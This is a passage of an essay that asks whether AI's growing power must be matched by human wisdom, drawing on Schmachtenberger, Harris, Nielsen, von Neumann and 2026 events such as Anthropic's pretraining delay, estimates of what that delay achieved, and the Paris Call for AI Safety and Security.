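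He also gave Hagens a reason to doubt that an algorithm could contain wisdom. He said optimisation is "the wrong framework" for thinking about everything that matters. An optimising program needs a measure of success, and it may sacrifice whatever the measure leaves out. More measures would help, but nobody can list everything of value. Schmachtenberger thinks every model of the world leaves something out, and he quoted the opening of the *Tao Te Ching*, which says that the Tao that can be put into words is not the eternal Tao.

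This is a good argument against writing wisdom down as a formula, but a weaker one against machine learning, because developers do not write out most of what a model learns. Harris told Williamson about a model that began answering questions in Farsi although nobody had set out to teach it the language. A model might pick up good judgement from human writing in the same way. But Harris told the story as a warning, since developers cannot look inside a model and see everything it has learned, so they would find it hard to tell whether it had become wise or had only learned to talk like wise people.

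## Whether AI requires the wisdom of gods

Harris's warning assumes that AI gives people something like the power of gods, or soon will. Some of AI's makers talk the same way. The National Catholic Reporter quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped make today's AI possible, as saying, "It really is godlike." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called his company's technology a "magic intelligence in the sky".

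### Description or advertisement

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that such language is a way of gaining power and money. He observes that the people who predict superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at every kind of thinking) most loudly are the ones building it. A company that convinces the public it is handling a dangerous god can present itself as the only one that can do so safely, then ask for enormous investment and light regulation, and keep the decisions for itself. Meanwhile, he argues, officials plan for hypothetical catastrophes and neglect the harm AI already does. Software times the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers, and moderators in poorer countries suffer trauma from viewing child abuse so that AI can learn to filter it out.

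This objection has some force because investors' money is involved. According to Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026), when Elon Musk's SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, a major part of its pitch depended on the industry being close to superintelligence. Maréchal describes the idea as an AI that would surpass people in wisdom as well as intellect and solve humanity's problems for it. Schmachtenberger's saying does little to promote such an AI, because it leaves people to find the wisdom themselves.

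Beliefs about AI matter even if they are wrong. In TIME's *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026), Liz Bucar, a professor of religion at Northeastern University, explains that an eschatology is a set of beliefs about where the world is heading that guides what people think they ought to do now. Bucar argues that technology leaders' eschatologies are shaping how they develop AI in private. An executive who expects a machine god may feel obliged to build it first, while Harris feels obliged to stop that race because he expects it to end in disaster. His "rite of passage" is also an eschatology, but that does not make it true or false.

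Some of the builders are plainly sincere. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, quotes his statement that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". Two Anthropic employees publicly backed him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%, according to Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*. Gilman thinks the number is little more than a guess, and sincere people can be wrong. But Coxon was not promoting Anthropic's product when he quit and denounced the company, so O'Sullivan's explanation cannot cover everyone who gives such warnings.

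One of O'Sullivan's points has also aged badly. He wrote that researchers had been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the twentieth century and kept pushing the date back. Less than a year later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day the community around Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude helped solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years, so it is more than a marketing story.

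Extraordinary ability in one field, such as proving theorems about prime numbers, does not give an AI a god's power to flatten a forest or spread a disease. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, suggests a more useful measure. He argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that what matters is how much power an AI gives its user or itself. Even a perfectly obedient system would be dangerous in the hands of a doomsday cult. By that measure, the proof matters mainly as a sign of what similar ability could do in biology or hacking.

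The proof does not answer O'Sullivan's complaint about who decides. If anything, it makes the complaint more pressing, because a company with such a system has more power than one whose chatbot writes poems. The saying can even help the people O'Sullivan criticises, since an executive may agree that godlike power needs godlike wisdom and conclude that his own company is the wise one. O'Sullivan sees something like this in Altman, who warns about AI while insisting on pressing ahead. Schmachtenberger's argument does not support such executives, because he thinks competition defeats the good intentions of careful founders too. Harris also campaigns on present harms, such as AI companions for children, so the charge of distracting people from present harms does not fit him well.

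### Learning by using the power

Even if AI gives people dangerous power, they may only be able to learn to handle it by having it. Steven Kotler and Peter Diamandis are hopeful, and argue in *We Are As Gods: A Survival Guide for the Age of Abundance* (2026) that technology can bring abundance. The book's title echoes Brand's line.

However, Danaylov, who interviewed Kotler, says Kotler thinks that abundance without purpose is a crisis of its own, and that godlike technology will not save people unless they cooperate on a large scale towards a shared aim. The book discusses John Calhoun's Universe 25, an experiment in which mice with unlimited food and no predators multiplied until their society collapsed. A mouse colony is weak evidence about people, but the warning is unexpected in a book about abundance, and it puts Kotler closer to Schmachtenberger than the book's title suggests.

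The mathematician John von Neumann made a stronger case for learning along the way. In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, he wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them. He thought safety could only be relative, and that it would come from "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He asked for patience, flexibility and intelligence, which ordinary people can have, and he thought humanity had come through similar tests. On this view, a society that put off powerful technology until it was wise enough would never become wise enough, because it would have no practice in handling such technology.

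Schmachtenberger thinks people overestimate how well the practice has gone. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024), which he wrote with colleagues, calls the current idea of progress immature because it ignores or plays down side effects. He discussed the paper with Hagens in The Great Simplification's *Moving from Naive to Authentic Progress* (2024).

According to the transcript from The Great Simplification, he distinguished advancement from betterment. Each new phone is more advanced than the last, but that does not make its owner's life better, and economic output rises with war and addiction as well as with things people want. The winners write the history, and peoples who lost wars and species that died out leave no account of how progress harmed them. Leaded petrol stopped engines from knocking, he said, but it also took a billion points off the world's IQ.

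People did learn from leaded petrol, but very slowly. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, about a century after it first went on sale. As an invented example, suppose people need thirty years to notice what a technology does and agree on a rule. A technology whose power doubles every ten years will be eight times as powerful by then, and one whose power doubles every two years will be more than 30,000 times as powerful. Von Neumann's small, correct decisions work only if people learn faster than the technology changes. This is a reason to try out weak AI systems early and to go more slowly as they become stronger.

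Schmachtenberger does not show that power has to wait for wisdom. One of his examples of wisdom comes from peoples of the Pacific Northwest, who lived among abundant salmon. When they made better hooks and longer lines, he told Hagens, their rules required them to spend less time fishing rather than catch more fish. In his account, they adopted the better gear together with a rule for its use, instead of waiting until they were wiser. This fits Harris's word "commensurate" better than it fits a demand that wisdom come first.

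Robert Wright, a journalist who writes about evolution, also treats AI as a test of humanity. In *The God Test* (2026), he describes advanced AI as an outcome of evolution and a great mind that may supersede the human one. He sees it as both an opportunity and a threat. Jacob Bacharach's review of the book in The New Republic, *Adopt AI or Die?*, begins with Pascal's wager, the advice to bet on God because so much depends on it. The philosopher Denis Diderot replied that an imam could say the same. Bacharach also mentions "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment in which a future AI tortures everyone who failed to help create it.

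The basilisk shows why high stakes alone are a bad guide. Harris concludes from the stakes that people should slow down, but someone who feared the basilisk would conclude that people should hurry. Any warning about godlike AI that depends only on how much there is to lose has this weakness. Schmachtenberger's argument has less of this weakness because it also depends on how rivals behave, which people can observe.

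### Virtue or institutions

Schmachtenberger's best example of wisdom is a law, the ancient ban on working on the Sabbath. He told Hagens that if some people work that day, they get ahead, and soon everybody has to work every day to keep up, which is the multipolar trap again. The law forbade the work to everyone, on pain of death, so nobody fell behind by resting. He says the law came from a wisdom tradition, which is fair, but most of the people who obeyed it did not have to be wise.

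Nielsen gives a modern reason to rely on more than good character. He asks how a society can stay safe enough to keep benefiting from science, and he worries about "recipes for ruin", which are simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen thinks people will probably discover one if science continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would make the discovery happen much sooner.

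If he is right, no improvement in human character could be enough on its own. Suppose people became so good that only one in a million would ever use such a recipe. In a world of eight billion, 8,000 people would still do so.

A society has other ways to protect itself. Nielsen points out that a recipe's danger depends on its surroundings, since a germ that would devastate one population may not harm another that is immune. The danger also depends on the order of inventions, because a missile is less dangerous if a working shield already exists. There might be no defence against the worst recipes, and the only protection would then be to suppress the research that leads to them. Ordinary prudence could help a government choose the order well, but the government would need institutions to carry out its choice.

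Pope Leo XIV came to a similar conclusion on 30 October 2026, when he spoke to AI scientists at the Vatican. "We already know many of the ethical principles" that should guide AI, he said, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, and people now need institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) adds that he asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear ways of holding people to account. He also valued prudence. In the Italian text of the speech, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he said that a reliable system is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control.

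One difficulty with relying on institutions is that they are slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree while an army cuts down his forest. Institutions can also fail when the people with the money and skills stop supporting them. OpenAI's non-profit board had the formal authority to restrain the company, and in November 2023 it tried to dismiss Altman because it doubted his candour. According to O'Sullivan, employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while the board members resigned.

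That episode is evidence for Schmachtenberger, because rules do little if the people they bind can ignore them. It also shows why the rules should come from outside the company, where a chief executive's popularity matters less. Still, far fewer people need to be virtuous than the saying suggests. The people who write a good law have to want it, and those who enforce it have to keep doing so when it becomes difficult.

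### Restraint among competitors in 2026

Schmachtenberger's argument predicts that competitors will find it very hard to hold back. Anthropic provided some evidence on this late in 2026, when it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security around the model and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

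In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also describes a "Race to the Top", in which prudence might spread through competition for employees. When new employees choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, almost always become more interested in the practice.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which encourages its rivals to do both. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

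The delay may also put off dangerous capabilities only briefly. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gave a median estimate of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The group also estimated the effect of waiting periods, which require a company to wait some days before using a new model for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposes that a law require 60 to 90 days.

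| Measure | What it would postpone | Median delay, according to Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI rapidly improves | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI rapidly improves | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
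| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

These results come from a model with wide uncertainty, but the first row makes sense. Anthropic's researchers kept working during the six weeks, so the January run can presumably use better methods than a November run would have. The two or three days are only about 5–7% of the advertised delay.

The delay is still evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Schmachtenberger, in which no competitor ever holds back, but it supports his view that one careful company cannot change much alone. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.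 Both describe a multipolar trap, but they disagree about whether anyone can negotiate a way out.

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. On 5 December 2026 the two rivals made the same prudent choice to withhold their methods. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that they told the American government first and that there was no immediate threat to the public. It does not name the algorithms.

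This is a better example of restraint than the training delay, because the companies had real power to do harm and chose not to spread that power. Their restraint took no godlike wisdom or love. Both companies use the internet and would have gained little by helping criminals attack it, so restraint was both prudent and in their own interest. But if two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third could find them too, and it may have different interests. Secrecy allows time to replace the old cryptography, and the companies have moved up their own switch to newer standards, which is now planned for the first half of 2027.

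Rivals with different interests need an agreement, and the one they reached in November was weak. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". Sharing alerts could help, since Schmachtenberger's worry about agreements was that nobody can see what the other side is doing. But the signers set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a company can keep its promise without slowing down. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.
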